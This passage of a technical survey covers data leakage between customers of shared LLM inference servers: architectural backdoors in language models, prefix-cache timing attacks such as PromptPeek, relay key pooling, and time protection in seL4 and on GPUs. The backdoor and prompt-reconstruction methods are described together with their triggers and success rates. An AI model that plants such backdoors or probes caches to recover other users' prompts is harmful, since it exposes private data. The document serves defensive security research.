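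Sun and Xiao note that in mixture-of-experts models, how long a step takes depends on the content of the tokens, even if the number of tokens stays the same. Ben's delays may therefore carry a little information about what others write, as well as how much they write. Nobody seems to have measured how much text, if any, an attacker could recover this way.

### Models that mix customers' data

An attacker who could alter the model before the provider installed it wouldn't need such subtle effects. In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues built language models with a few extra operations that did nothing until a request contained a secret trigger. The model then copied data from one customer's place in the batch to another's, so the attacker could receive another customer's reply or replace it with one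 of their own.

These two attacks work every time, because the altered model simply moves the data. A third kind pushes the model towards a certain behaviour, such as repeating the victim's prompt in its answer. The most effective versions succeeded in 88% to 100% of tests on three small models, compared with 5% to 8% for the unaltered models.

The attacker can't choose whose data they get, since the server decides who shares a batch. They also first have to get the altered model into use. Küchler and colleagues think code reviews may prevent this at the leading AI companies. They worry more about smaller operators who download models that strangers have converted or modified.

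They also wrote a program that checks a model before use. It numbers the customers in a batch and tracks those numbers through every operation. For each intermediate value, it keeps only the smallest and largest numbers among the customers whose data could have influenced it. A value that depends only on customer 3 has the label (3, 3). If the model combines it with a value from customer 7, the result has the label (3, 7), and the two different numbers show that the customers' data have mixed. The model passes if every output depends only on data from the customer who will receive it.

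This proves noninterference for the model's calculations, which no test with sample prompts could do. The proof doesn't cover timing, and it holds only for the input size that the program checked, so a provider has to repeat the check for every size in use. Each check took less than half an hour.

Küchler and colleagues ran the program on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. It proved 361 safe and found that 269 mixed data between customers. It reached neither conclusion about the other 1,050. The program handles only one file format and doesn't yet support every operation in it.

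The 269 files contained no backdoor and leaked because of dynamic quantization, which saves computation by rounding numbers to a small set of levels. The smallest and largest values set the range of the levels, and in these files those values were taken across the whole batch. If the values range from −1 to 1, 256 levels are about 0.008 apart. If Ana's text then produces a single value of 10, the levels stretch from −1 to 10 and are about 0.043 apart, so the model rounds Ben's numbers more than five times as coarsely.

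*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) cites an attack called Quantamination that uses shared quantization levels to leak data across a batch. Küchler and colleagues had thought such an attack might be difficult. Setting the levels separately for each customer would, in principle, be a simple fix. The 269 files all used one particular operation, so they are not evidence that vLLM or SGLang mixes data in the same way.

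### Replies that reach the wrong customer

The best-known case of an AI service showing customers each other's data came from a fault outside the model. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI reported a few days later that the fault was in an open-source library its servers used to fetch user information from a cache.

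The mistake closely resembles a slot misalignment. Many requests shared a connection to the cache, and the software matched answers to requests by order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request could then receive it, just as Ana's listener can get Ben's slot on a misaligned telephone line.

The mismatch usually caused an error because the answer was of the wrong type, but sometimes the answer looked valid and the user saw somebody else's data. OpenAI said the first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to others. The bug may have exposed payment-related information, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

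The connection to the cache had no equivalent of the alignment pattern that lets a telephone receiver detect that it has lost its place. OpenAI's remedy was to check that returned data belonged to the user who had requested it, which in effect added the addresses that TDM leaves out to save space.

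## Can a shared prompt cache be hidden from other customers?

A server can reveal what customers write if they share a prefix cache, even when it sends every reply to the right customer. A prefix cache is a KV cache that the server keeps after a request ends and reuses when a later prompt begins with the same text, so it doesn't have to process that text again. In *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), Addagada found that a small model on a data-centre GPU took 150 milliseconds to begin its reply when a prompt opened with 2,119 tokens of new text, and 33 milliseconds when those tokens were already in the cache.

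Ben can measure that difference. If he sends a long text for the first time and the reply starts unusually fast, somebody else has probably sent the same text recently.

### How the server finds a match

vLLM divides a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens. It gives each block a key, a number calculated from the block's tokens and the key of the block before. When a new prompt arrives, the server looks up its keys in order. It reuses stored blocks up to the first key it can't find, and processes everything after that point.

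Suppose Ana sends a contract of 1,000 tokens, and Ben later sends a version that differs from the 501st token on. The first 31 blocks, or 496 tokens, match. The next block contains the change, so the server processes that block and all the later ones. If only the fifth token differs, the server has to process every block. It can't reuse the later blocks, even though their text is the same, because the numbers it stores for a token depend on all the text before it.

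Sharing a prompt cache is useful when many prompts begin with the same text. Customers of the same application often send the same long instructions ahead of their own questions. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports reuse rates of 9%, 25% and 63% between different users in three collections of prompts.

A hit only confirms Ben's guess, without giving him new text or showing who sent the original, so the danger depends on how many guesses he needs. Addagada works out two extremes. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, a block of 16 unknown tokens has about 10⁸³ possible contents, far too many to try. But if a bank's application always puts the same words around an account number, an attacker who knows those words can check one number with a single request. Large blocks therefore protect free text much better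 than text that follows a known template.

Ben also gets only one clean test of each text, because his own prompt goes into the cache and a second try may hit the blocks he just wrote.

### What tests of commercial services found

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 17 commercial services in September and October 2024. One account sent a long prompt of random letters, and another then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. For comparison, the testers sent prompts of entirely new random letters. No real customer would have sent the same random letters, so only the testers' prompts could cause cache hits.

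Without a cache, both kinds of prompt should take equally long. Gu and colleagues reported a cache only if a timing difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred million tests. They tested first within a single account, then between two accounts in the same organisation, and finally between two unrelated customers.

They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven, unrelated customers shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI this affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as the company's documentation said. Anthropic's chat model also shared its cache only within an organisation.

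Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the results came out.

From the hits, Gu and colleagues could also infer that OpenAI's embedding model processes text in one direction, which OpenAI had not made public. A server can reuse the beginning of a prompt that has a new ending only if the model works this way.

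The services that passed may still have had caches. DeepSeek kept a separate cache for each user. Its replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, but the testers couldn't see any difference in timing. Detection also became harder with prompts well below 1,000 tokens, and was close to guessing for very short ones.

Gu and colleagues did not manage to reconstruct anyone's prompt. Doing so token by token requires detecting a single extra token in the cache, which they could not do reliably. One wrong token also makes every later guess fail, since only exact matches count.

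### Reconstructing prompts in the laboratory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, reconstructed other customers' prompts from the order of replies, a clearer signal than response time. The version of SGLang they studied served the waiting prompt with the longest cached match first, so a correct guess was answered before wrong ones. Their attack, PromptPeek, used this to recover prompts one token at a time.

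The researchers tested the attack on their own server, with a 13-billion-parameter model on one GPU and simulated users. The average success rate was 95% when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt, and 98% when the attacker knew the user's input and wanted the instructions around it. It was 99% when the attacker knew the instructions and wanted the input, but that figure includes partial recoveries. When the attacker knew the prompt's template, 60 requests were enough to find out a user's gender, age, weight and height.

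The attacker used a copy of the server's model to make guesses. The victim's prompt had to stay in memory long enough for the attack to work, and memory filled faster with more users and more guesses. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to SGLang's developers and to OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic, and ByteDance had acknowledged it by the time the paper came out.

This signal depends on the order in which the server handles requests. SGLang now handles them in order of arrival by default, as do the other servers that Sun and Xiao examined. The difference in processing time exists regardless of the order.

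### Who shares a cache now

Large providers now limit sharing to accounts that belong together. *CacheSolidarity* lists these boundaries:

| Service | Who can share a cache |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users in the same organisation |
| Anthropic | Users in the same workspace (previously the same organisation) |
| Azure OpenAI | Users of the same subscription |
| Amazon Bedrock | Users of the same account or organisation |
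| Google Vertex AI | Users of the same project |
| vLLM | Everyone on the server, unless the operator separates them |

Provider documents that Sun and Xiao checked in October 2026 also limit cache sharing to a single organisation, workspace or account. According to the documents, providers keep cached text for between about five minutes and 24 hours. Fireworks, one of the seven providers that shared caches in 2024, now gives timing attacks as a reason for separating caches.

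vLLM's developers added an option for separating customers after the risk entered the public register of security flaws in 2025. A company that runs its own server has to switch it on.

### A different salt for each customer

Servers usually separate customers with a salt, an extra value they mix into the key of a prompt's first block. Each later key depends on the one before, so the salt changes all of them. If Ana and Ben have different salts, the same contract gets different keys, and Ben's requests never match Ana's blocks. In Addagada's system, KVGov, the server takes about a millionth of a second to calculate the salt from its own secret and the customer's identity.

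Salting by account hides from Ben whether Ana has sent a particular text, but her activity still shows in his delays. The method can therefore meet the standard of noninterference only if that activity isn't secret and the length and timing of her requests don't depend on her words.

With separate caches, the server has to process the same text again for each customer. Chu and colleagues found that this made customers wait 2% to 9% longer for the first token with a 13-billion-parameter model, and 8% to 39% longer with a 70-billion-parameter one. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit of caching, because unrelated users seldom send long identical texts. That is plausible for ordinary chat, but less so for an application that puts the same instructions in front of every question.

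Addagada proposes a faster version for such applications. The server shares the common instructions and adds the salt only where the customer's own text begins. Addagada estimates that this would save 93% as much time as full sharing with 2,000 tokens of instructions and 119 of private text, but 63% as much with only 1,500 tokens of instructions. Addagada calculated both figures from measured processing times, and nobody seems to have tested the design on a working server.

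Sharing the instructions can help an attacker, although Addagada argues that it gives an attacker nothing, since every customer of the application sends them. Ben can still find out whether anyone is using those instructions. If Ana's company is the only one that does, a cache hit reveals that it is active. The instructions may also be confidential, as Addagada acknowledges elsewhere in the paper.

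### Sharing only what looks safe

Other designs are meant to keep more of the savings by deciding block by block what customers may share. SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, treats each new block as private until a detector clears it. Fixed rules look for things like phone numbers, then a small language model checks the text and passes doubtful cases to the main model. These checks run in the background, so customers don't wait for them. If the use of a shared block later looks like an attack, the system makes the block private again.

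Chu and colleagues report up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches. In over 94% of their tests, the attacker couldn't reliably tell hits on sensitive text from misses.

Such a detector has to recognise every way a prompt can reveal a secret. *CacheSolidarity* reimplemented SafeKV and found that it missed about 3% of prompts containing secrets. In one of them, a person mentioned working in the only bakery in the city, a detail with no name or number for a rule to catch.

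CacheSolidarity tracks who uses each piece of cached text, not what the text means. Each block has a label naming its owner and a flag that is initially off. Suppose Ana's prompt fills five blocks and Ben's begins with the same two. Ben reuses both, but the server then flags the second. If Carla later sends the same prompt as Ana, she can reuse the first two blocks but not the third, because only the owner of the block after a flagged one can reuse the cache beyond the flag.

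This stops someone who tries one name after another in the same form. The first wrong guess shares the words before the name and sets a flag there, so the second guess can't reach Ana's block even if it is right.

CacheSolidarity proves that an attacker learns nothing about other customers' cached text unless the secret is in the first block, which has no earlier block to flag, or the attacker's first guess is right. In four collections of real prompts, at most 1.35% of prompts had secrets in the first block, and a language model guessed an average of 3.24% of the secrets on the first attempt. The system achieved up to 70% more cache reuse than separate caches and up to 30% shorter waits. The paper still recommends separate caches for anyone who needs absolute security.

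A simpler idea is to keep the cache shared but disguise the timing. Gu and colleagues suggested delaying replies to cache hits so that they look like misses. Customers would not get faster replies, but the provider would still save GPU time. Addagada simulated random delays with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, alongside the salt, KVGov's main defence. They cut the success of a version of PromptPeek from 100% to below 1%, but a simulated attack that tested directly for a match still succeeded every time.

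### The saved time moves down the queue

Sun and Xiao found that disguising the hit request isn't enough, because the time it saves also reaches the requests behind it.

Suppose Ben sends a prompt that begins with a 1,024-token text, and 16 more requests are waiting behind it. On the server Sun and Xiao used, processing such a text took about 68 milliseconds. If the text is already in the cache, the server skips that work, and each of the 16 waiting requests finishes 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

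If the provider holds Ben's reply back for 68 milliseconds, it looks like a miss, but the other 16 replies still arrive early. If those are also Ben's, he can learn from their timing that Ana's text was in the cache, even though none of them contains any of it.

Because the server works in steps, a very small saving from a cache hit may let a waiting request finish in an earlier step, which brings its reply forward by the length of a whole step. On an idle server, a 16-token hit moved other replies by about 156 milliseconds. The attacker gained an advantage of 0.07 from the delay of the request that hit the cache, but 0.987 from the other requests.

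Sun and Xiao then added other customers by replaying a public recording of Microsoft Azure traffic on one vLLM server with an 8-billion-parameter model. In each trial, the attacker used one probe to decide whether the victim had sent a certain text. At up to half the server's capacity, the attacker's advantage was between 0.98 and 1.00 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

These figures come from the second and third of three runs. In the first run, a design flaw lowered the advantage for 256-token texts to between 0.50 and 0.94. Sun and Xiao corrected the flaw before the second run and changed no settings for the third, so they are unlikely to have tuned the method to fit the results.

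A probe here is one test of the suspected text. Each came with a burst of the attacker's own requests, between 20 and 176 in total. An attacker can send that many within ordinary rate limits, using a few accounts if necessary.

Even with an advantage of 0.98, false alarms can make up a large share of Ben's positive answers if few of the texts he tries are in the cache. Sun and Xiao calculate that a positive answer would be right at least 62% of the time if one text in a hundred is cached, and at least 14% of the time if one in a thousand is. The method therefore suits someone with a short list of likely texts, such as a company that wants to know whether a rival has been reading a particular document.

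They tested such a case with a program that looks up Wikipedia passages before answering a question. The attacker knew when the victim asked a question and had to identify which of four passages the program had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

### How much random delay would be enough?

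Random delays work badly against this attack because the attacker can average many requests that all have the same shift. If 16 replies each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, their average has a standard deviation of 20/√16, or 5 milliseconds. A 68-millisecond shift is easy to detect against noise that small. When Sun and Xiao added Addagada's 20-millisecond noise to their recordings, the advantage stayed at or above 0.987 at loads of up to half capacity.

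Bringing it down to 0.1 on an idle server required random delays that averaged 9 to 16 times the shift. Depending on the size of the shift, this added an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every reply, including those that didn't involve a cache hit. A provider would lose far more time than the cache saves.

### Where the attack gets weaker

At three quarters of capacity, the attacker's advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98, mainly because the server had removed the victim's text to free memory before the attacker looked for it. At 90% of capacity and above, the attacker's requests and the normal traffic together overloaded the server.

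Large services spread their traffic over many servers. Sun and Xiao tested two and four, each with its own cache and loaded to half capacity:

| How requests reach a server | Advantage, 1,024 tokens | Advantage, 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One server | At least 0.98 | At least 0.98 |
| Two servers, sent to the one with the longest match | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Four servers, sent to the one with the longest match | 0.60 | 0.98 |
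| Two servers in rotation, one probe | 0.45 | Not reported |
| Four servers in rotation, one probe | 0.11 | Not reported |
| Two servers in rotation, one probe for each | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Four servers in rotation, one probe for each | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Simple rotation defends against probing by making the cache less useful. If Ben's probe has only a one-in-four chance of reaching the server that holds Ana's text, an honest customer who would have benefited from that cached text has the same chance.

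Short texts are harder to detect when the server handles more tokens in each step. On GPUs where vLLM's default budget was 8,192 tokens per step instead of 2,048, the advantage in detecting 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45. Single blocks of 16 tokens could be detected only when the server was idle.

Sun and Xiao didn't test any commercial service, so it is unknown how well the attack would work on one. They tested only whether a whole text was in the cache, and don't claim to reconstruct prompts.

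### Do the selective defences still help?

Chu et al. and CacheSolidarity both judged their systems by what an attacker learns from the request that hits the cache. Sun and Xiao ran CacheSolidarity's published code, after fixing a bug that left old flags on reused memory, and measured what an attacker learns from the other requests. The first hit by a second customer gave the attacker an advantage of about 0.98.

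This doesn't contradict the CacheSolidarity proof, which excludes correct first guesses. The disagreement is about how often they happen. The 3.24% figure comes from a language model that had to guess a missing secret, but someone who already has a copy of the document can submit it as their first guess.

The flags, which the server keeps to protect customers, also turned out to leak information. Where Ana's prompt sets a flag depends on what she wrote, and the flag determines how much of Ben's next prompt can hit the cache. Sun and Xiao could detect this with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

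CacheSolidarity also has a feature that switches the protection off when the server is so busy that hits and misses look alike. The published code lacks this feature, so Sun and Xiao couldn't test it. The feature compares only the delays of the requests that hit. At a quarter and half of capacity, those delays gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token text, while the other requests gave at least 0.98. The feature could therefore switch the protection off while an attacker can still get a clear answer.

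Sun and Xiao didn't run SafeKV, but its design leaves the same gap for any text that the detector clears. Even if a document is public, the fact that Ana's lawyers are reading it may be secret. SafeKV and CacheSolidarity don't stop a competitor from checking for a known text, but they do make it harder to reconstruct private details by trial and error. That may be enough for a company that shares a server among its own departments.

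### Why any visible benefit is a signal

Sun and Xiao proved that no design can let Ben benefit from Ana's cached text without also letting him learn that she sent it.

Suppose Ben's reply starts either after 50 milliseconds or after 150. The provider adds some randomness to protect Ana. If she has sent the same text, Ben gets the fast reply 70% of the time, and if she hasn't, he gets it 20% of the time. Thanks to Ana, his average wait is shorter by

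(0.7 − 0.2) × 100 = 50 milliseconds.

Ben guesses "yes" whenever the reply is fast, so his advantage is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. His average time saving depends on the same difference, so the provider can't reduce his advantage without also reducing the time he saves. To limit his advantage to 0.01, it can save him no more than 1 millisecond on average, and to limit it to zero, it can't save him any time.

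The theorem extends this to any benefit with a limited range R, which is 100 milliseconds in the example. Let ε be the largest advantage that the provider allows an attacker with one probe, and let k be the number of other customers who have sent the text. Then

average benefit ≤ R · k · ε.

A lower price can reveal a cache hit just as a faster response can. If a provider charges less for cached tokens, Ben can tell from his bill whether his prompt was already in the cache.

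The number k appears because the proof removes the text from one customer at a time. Each removal can change what Ben sees by at most ε, so k removals can change it by at most k · ε. This limit allows a text that a thousand customers use to bring a large benefit while revealing very little about any one of them, but the theorem doesn't show that such a scheme exists. For a contract that only Ana has sent, k is 1, so the limit rules out a large benefit when ε is small.

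The result applies to customers who stay within their rate limits, and again assumes that the length and timing of requests don't depend on their content. It also covers only what customers gain, since a provider could in principle keep the whole saving for itself by timing every reply as if no customer had ever reused another's cached text, though Sun and Xiao show that this requires extra waiting time.

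They conclude that a provider should present sharing between customers as a choice to accept some leakage, and not sell it as safe because the hits are hidden. Their proof supports this for benefits that customers can see. Salting by account avoids the problem because Ben gets no benefit from Ana's text, but the provider must know that Ana and Ben are different customers.

### Customers behind a reseller

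Many people reach a language model through a relay, a company that buys access from providers and passes it on to its own customers. If Ana and Ben use the same relay, the provider may see only the relay's account. The provider then gives that account one salt, so Ana and Ben share a cache.

*CacheProbe* (2026) tested this with OpenRouter, a relay that gives access to models from many providers. With the default settings, OpenRouter customers shared caches with each other at all three providers in the test. These providers kept caches separate when customers connected directly or used OpenRouter with their own provider accounts. Other users could detect the sharing from response times and information returned with the replies.

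The providers kept accounts separate as intended in these tests, but OpenRouter had put many customers into one account. *KeyPooling* (2026), an earlier study by Sun, Xiao and others, calls this loss of identity key pooling. It adds that programs that let a model use tools make the problem worse. These programs send long public instructions and tool descriptions before the user's private request, which provides the long matching text that most caches require.

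Checking a relay once can't tell a customer whether their cached prompts are hidden from other customers on every route. *KeyPooling* argues that separation depends on the exact route a request takes, so the same relay may give customers separate caches with one provider and a shared cache with another. A test that finds no sharing may also have failed to reach the cache.

Only the relay can tell its customers apart, so Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, and that relays send the group's salt with every request. vLLM already accepts a salt with each request. The same method would work for a company that wants to separate its own teams within one account.

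A relay may hesitate to give users separate salts because the provider must process the same long instructions again for each new salt. *CacheProbe* recommends that OpenRouter separate its users anyway. Until a relay does so, customers with sensitive data can use their own provider accounts or go to the provider directly.

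## What would a leak-free slot need?

Operating systems have long stopped programs from reading each other's memory, but not from timing each other's effects on the hardware. Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) argued in *Time Protection* that operating systems should prevent both. Their method, time protection, sets five requirements for programs that take turns on a processor. They built it into seL4, a small operating-system (OS) kernel, and measured what still leaked on an Intel and an Arm processor. An OS kernel controls the hardware and decides which program runs, and is unrelated to the kernels that run on a GPU.

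The OS kernel can keep Ana's work from affecting Ben's in two ways. It can reset a component before handing it over, which works only if the two tenants use it one after the other. Or it can divide the component so that each tenant has a part the other never touches, which also works if they use it at the same time.

Large caches can be divided without special hardware, by page colouring. The OS kernel hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes, and a page's address determines which part of the cache can hold it. Pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. If all Ana's pages are red and all Ben's are blue, neither can displace the other's data. A cache of size S has

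S / (w · P)

colours, where P is the page size and w is the number of places in the cache that can hold a given piece of data. The L2 cache of the Intel processor holds 256 kilobytes and has w = 8, so it has 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours. Its L1 data cache holds 32 kilobytes, also with w = 8, and so has only one colour. Ana and Ben can't divide one colour between them, so the OS kernel has to reset the L1 cache.

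### The five requirements

The OS kernel must flush all state inside a processor core whenever the tenant changes. This includes the L1 caches, the translation cache and the branch predictor, which records a program's recent decisions to help the processor predict the next ones.

Each tenant also needs a private copy of the OS kernel. Otherwise Ana and Ben run the same kernel code, which leaves the same kind of footprint in the cache as a shared program would. Ge and colleagues tested this with two programs whose own memory was already coloured. One made different requests to the kernel, and the other could partly tell from the cache which request the first had made. This leaked 0.79 bits per 2-millisecond round, or 395 bits a second. With separate kernels, the leak fell to 0.0006 bits per round.

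Some data, such as the record of whose turn comes next, has to stay shared. The third requirement is that access to this data be deterministic enough to carry no signal. Ge and colleagues loaded all of it into the cache at every switch, so the next tenant always found it there.

The fourth requirement is to pad every flush to its longest possible duration. The OS kernel flushes the core, then waits until a fixed time before letting the next tenant start.

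Finally, the OS kernel has to keep one tenant's interrupts out of another's turn. An interrupt is a signal from a device or timer that makes the processor break off its work. If Ana sets a timer that goes off during Ben's turn, he notices the break. In the test, an interrupt split the receiver's 10-millisecond turns into stretches of about 0.5 and 9.5 milliseconds. When the OS kernel blocked all interrupts except the current tenant's and the one that ends the turn, every turn ran unbroken for 10 milliseconds again.

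### Why an unpadded flush leaks

As on a GPU, a flush takes longer if the processor must first copy changed data to memory. The L1 data cache on the Intel processor has 512 lines of 64 bytes. If copying one line takes 20 nanoseconds, the flush takes 2 microseconds longer when Ana has changed 100 lines than when she has changed none, and about 10 microseconds longer when she has changed all 512. Ben can measure how late his turn starts and estimate how many lines she changed, so the flush itself leaks information.

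An unpadded flush leaked 1.4 bits per observation on the Arm processor and 0.008 bits on the Intel processor. With padding to 62.5 microseconds on Arm and 58.8 on Intel, Ge and colleagues found no evidence of a leak on either.

The padding must also cover delays before the flush begins. If Ana makes a long request to the OS kernel just before her turn ends, the kernel may respond late to the end of the turn. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019) therefore count the padding from when Ana's turn was due to end, and Ben's turn can't start until the padding is over. They point out that during long padding the processor could run another of Ana's programs instead of sitting idle, as long as the OS kernel stops that program early enough to switch on time.

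### What still leaked

Ge and colleagues tested covert channels to find the worst case. They measured mutual information in millibits (thousandths of a bit) per observation. Random noise makes this figure slightly positive even without a leak. To estimate how high a figure noise alone could plausibly produce, they repeated the calculation 100 times on data shuffled to break any link between sender and receiver. The table gives that limit in brackets.

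| Channel | Intel, unprotected | Intel, time protection | Arm, unprotected | Arm, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Translation cache | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
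| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Two of the leaks measured on Intel exceed the limit. The instruction cache's leak is barely over it, and Ge and colleagues consider that leak negligible. The L2 cache leaked about one bit in every 20 observations, even though they had divided it by colour. They blame the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next and fetches it early. With the data prefetcher switched off, the leak fell to 6.4 millibits, still above the noise limit of 4.1.

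On Arm, no figure exceeds its limit, but the test for branch targets was too noisy to detect the original leak even if time protection had done nothing. Noise alone could have produced 73.5 millibits, nearly ten times the size of that leak. A separate test with a more thorough flush was precise enough to detect it and found no leak.

Ge and colleagues also reproduced a known side channel, in which a spy program on another core monitored the shared cache while the victim's encryption program used its secret key. The spy program could detect a pattern that depended on the key. Colouring removed this pattern. Flushing between turns could not have removed it, because the two programs ran at the same time.

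The protection slowed most programs only slightly. On Intel, flushing and refilling the L1 caches took up to 27 microseconds, compared with 520 for all caches. That is 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn, rather than 5%. Ge and colleagues then ran two programs on each processor alongside an attacker that constantly used the caches. With half the cache and full padding, the two programs on Intel took 0.1% and 5.5% longer than without protection. With three quarters of the cache, the slowdown was at most 0.4%. One of the programs on Arm ran 2% faster with half the cache, because the attacker could no longer displace its data.

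### A processor instruction that clears the core

The Intel processor had no instruction that emptied only the L1 caches, so seL4 had to displace their old contents by reading and jumping through blocks of memory as large as the caches. This method relies on undocumented details of the hardware, and processor designers can offer a more dependable one.

*Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed an instruction called fence.t for RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. After fence.t runs, a program's speed no longer depends on what ran on the core before it. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) compared fence.t with flushing by software alone, which left some channels open and slowed the processor considerably. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*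 (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that the instruction added 0.4% to the size of the core and took no longer than flushing the L1 data cache.

That core was simple. Faster processors carry out instructions out of order, and some of their hidden state is harder to clear. For example, when a program stores a number in "register 5", the processor puts it in one of a much larger set of physical registers and records which one in a table. The table affects speed, so it can leak information, but if the processor simply erased it, it could no longer find the program's numbers.

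Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) solved this in *fence.t.s* by having the OS kernel first save the registers in memory. The processor then clears its caches, predictors and internal storage cells, and the kernel restores the registers and waits until a fixed time. The OpenC910 processor they used already had instructions for most of these steps. They had to add only one, which clears the storage cells, and it made no notable difference to the size of the chip.

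They padded the whole sequence to 15,000 clock cycles, or 0.15% of a 10-million-cycle turn. Their test programs ran 1.0% slower on average and none slowed by more than 1.6%, so most of the slowdown probably came from starting each turn with empty caches and predictors. None of the three channels they measured leaked more than noise could explain. They ran the tests on a programmable chip at 50 megahertz. They chose 15,000 cycles because it was enough in every experiment, but time protection requires a proven worst case.

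### What the proof says so far

Tests can cover only the channels that somebody thought of. Heiser and colleagues argued that a proof could cover the rest, even though nobody can predict exactly how long a modern processor takes over each instruction. Suppose an instruction takes the time

t = f(s),

where s is the state of all the hardware that affects its speed. The function f may be unknown and very complicated, but the same s always gives the same t. If no part of s depends on Ana's secrets when Ben runs, his timing can't depend on them either. The proof then needs only to establish who can change which part of the hardware, and seL4's existing proofs already deal with that kind of question.

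Buckley and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem that a computer has checked. They don't know in what order a processor will access memory, so they keep a list of all the addresses that a tenant's work might touch. The theorem says that no secret reaches hardware state that the next tenant can observe, provided that

- the listed addresses always lie within the tenant's own part of memory;
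- the OS kernel flushes and pads correctly at every switch;
- seL4's ordinary proof of confidentiality still holds when it includes the list.

In 2023 the proof that seL4 meets these conditions was still unfinished. The theorem also requires that the hardware's flush reset everything in the core within a known maximum time, and that data of one colour never affect access to data of another. The theorem covers a single core running one program at a time, with tenants who exchange no messages. It leaves out shared connections and memory controllers, as well as physical signals such as heat and power use.

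The attempt at a proof revealed a flaw that the earlier tests had missed. Loading the shared data into the cache at every switch doesn't satisfy the third requirement, because what the cache keeps can still depend on earlier accesses. Buckley and colleagues concluded that seL4 could avoid the problem by sharing almost nothing. The data still shared, mainly the record of who runs next, is public, and the OS kernel always reads it in the same order.

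The proof is still incomplete. The project was on hold for lack of funding until January 2025, according to *Time Protection*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group behind this work. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) reported that keeping the list had broken the existing proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those already repaired. The team now uses a fixed set of addresses for each tenant instead. The proof for seL4's abstract model is in progress, and the proof for the actual code has to follow. Liang (2025) demonstrated a method for the code on a small part of the kernel in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*.

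The hardware also has to be correct. According to Trustworthy Systems, a company called PlanV is going to verify the circuits that implement fence.t, and a RISC-V task group is considering adding the instruction to the standard.

### Which requirements can a GPU meet?

The seL4 researchers could change the OS kernel themselves, but a cloud operator depends on the GPU's vendor for most of the equivalent changes. The table applies the requirements to a GPU that tenants take turns using, with a separate row for the L2 cache, which seL4 divides by colour.

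| Requirement | What it means on a GPU | Can an operator meet it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Flush private state | Clear registers, local memory, L1 caches and translation caches | Partly |
| Divide or flush the L2 cache | Give each tenant separate colours, or empty the cache at each switch | No known way on the NVIDIA GPUs tested |
| Separate copies of the OS kernel | Separate drivers and firmware | Partly: virtual machines have their own drivers but share firmware |
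| Deterministic shared data | Scheduler's records look the same to Ben whatever Ana did | Unknown |
| Pad every switch | Start each turn at a fixed time | No: NVIDIA's fixed-share scheduler lets turns overrun and compensates later |
| Separate interrupts | No signals or data transfers of Ana's during Ben's turn | Unknown for the GPU; possible on the host computer |

The answer in the first row is partial because, as described earlier, GPUs clear only some of this state between tenants.

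Padding may be the hardest requirement to meet from outside the GPU. An operator could insert a pause between turns, but only the GPU's own scheduler can guarantee that one program has stopped, the flush is complete and the next program starts on time.

Time protection suits a time-sliced GPU better than a server's main processor in one respect. The main processor has many cores, and cloud companies usually let different tenants use them at the same time. On a time-sliced GPU, one tenant gets all the processors during its turn, so tenants don't compete for the connections between them, and the L2 cache only needs to be flushed between turns, not divided among tenants.

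Flushing the L2 cache also makes it easier for tenants to share one copy of a model's weights. Page colouring rules out shared memory pages, so each tenant would need a separate copy. For a model with 8 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, that is 16 gigabytes per tenant. If the GPU flushes the cache at every switch, all tenants could in principle use one copy in main memory, as long as nobody can change it.

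### Slots for shared wires and memory

If tenants compute at the same time on different parts of a chip, they compete for the network that links its processors and for the controllers that handle access to main memory. Flushing doesn't help, because a tenant can detect the competition as it happens, even if no trace remains.

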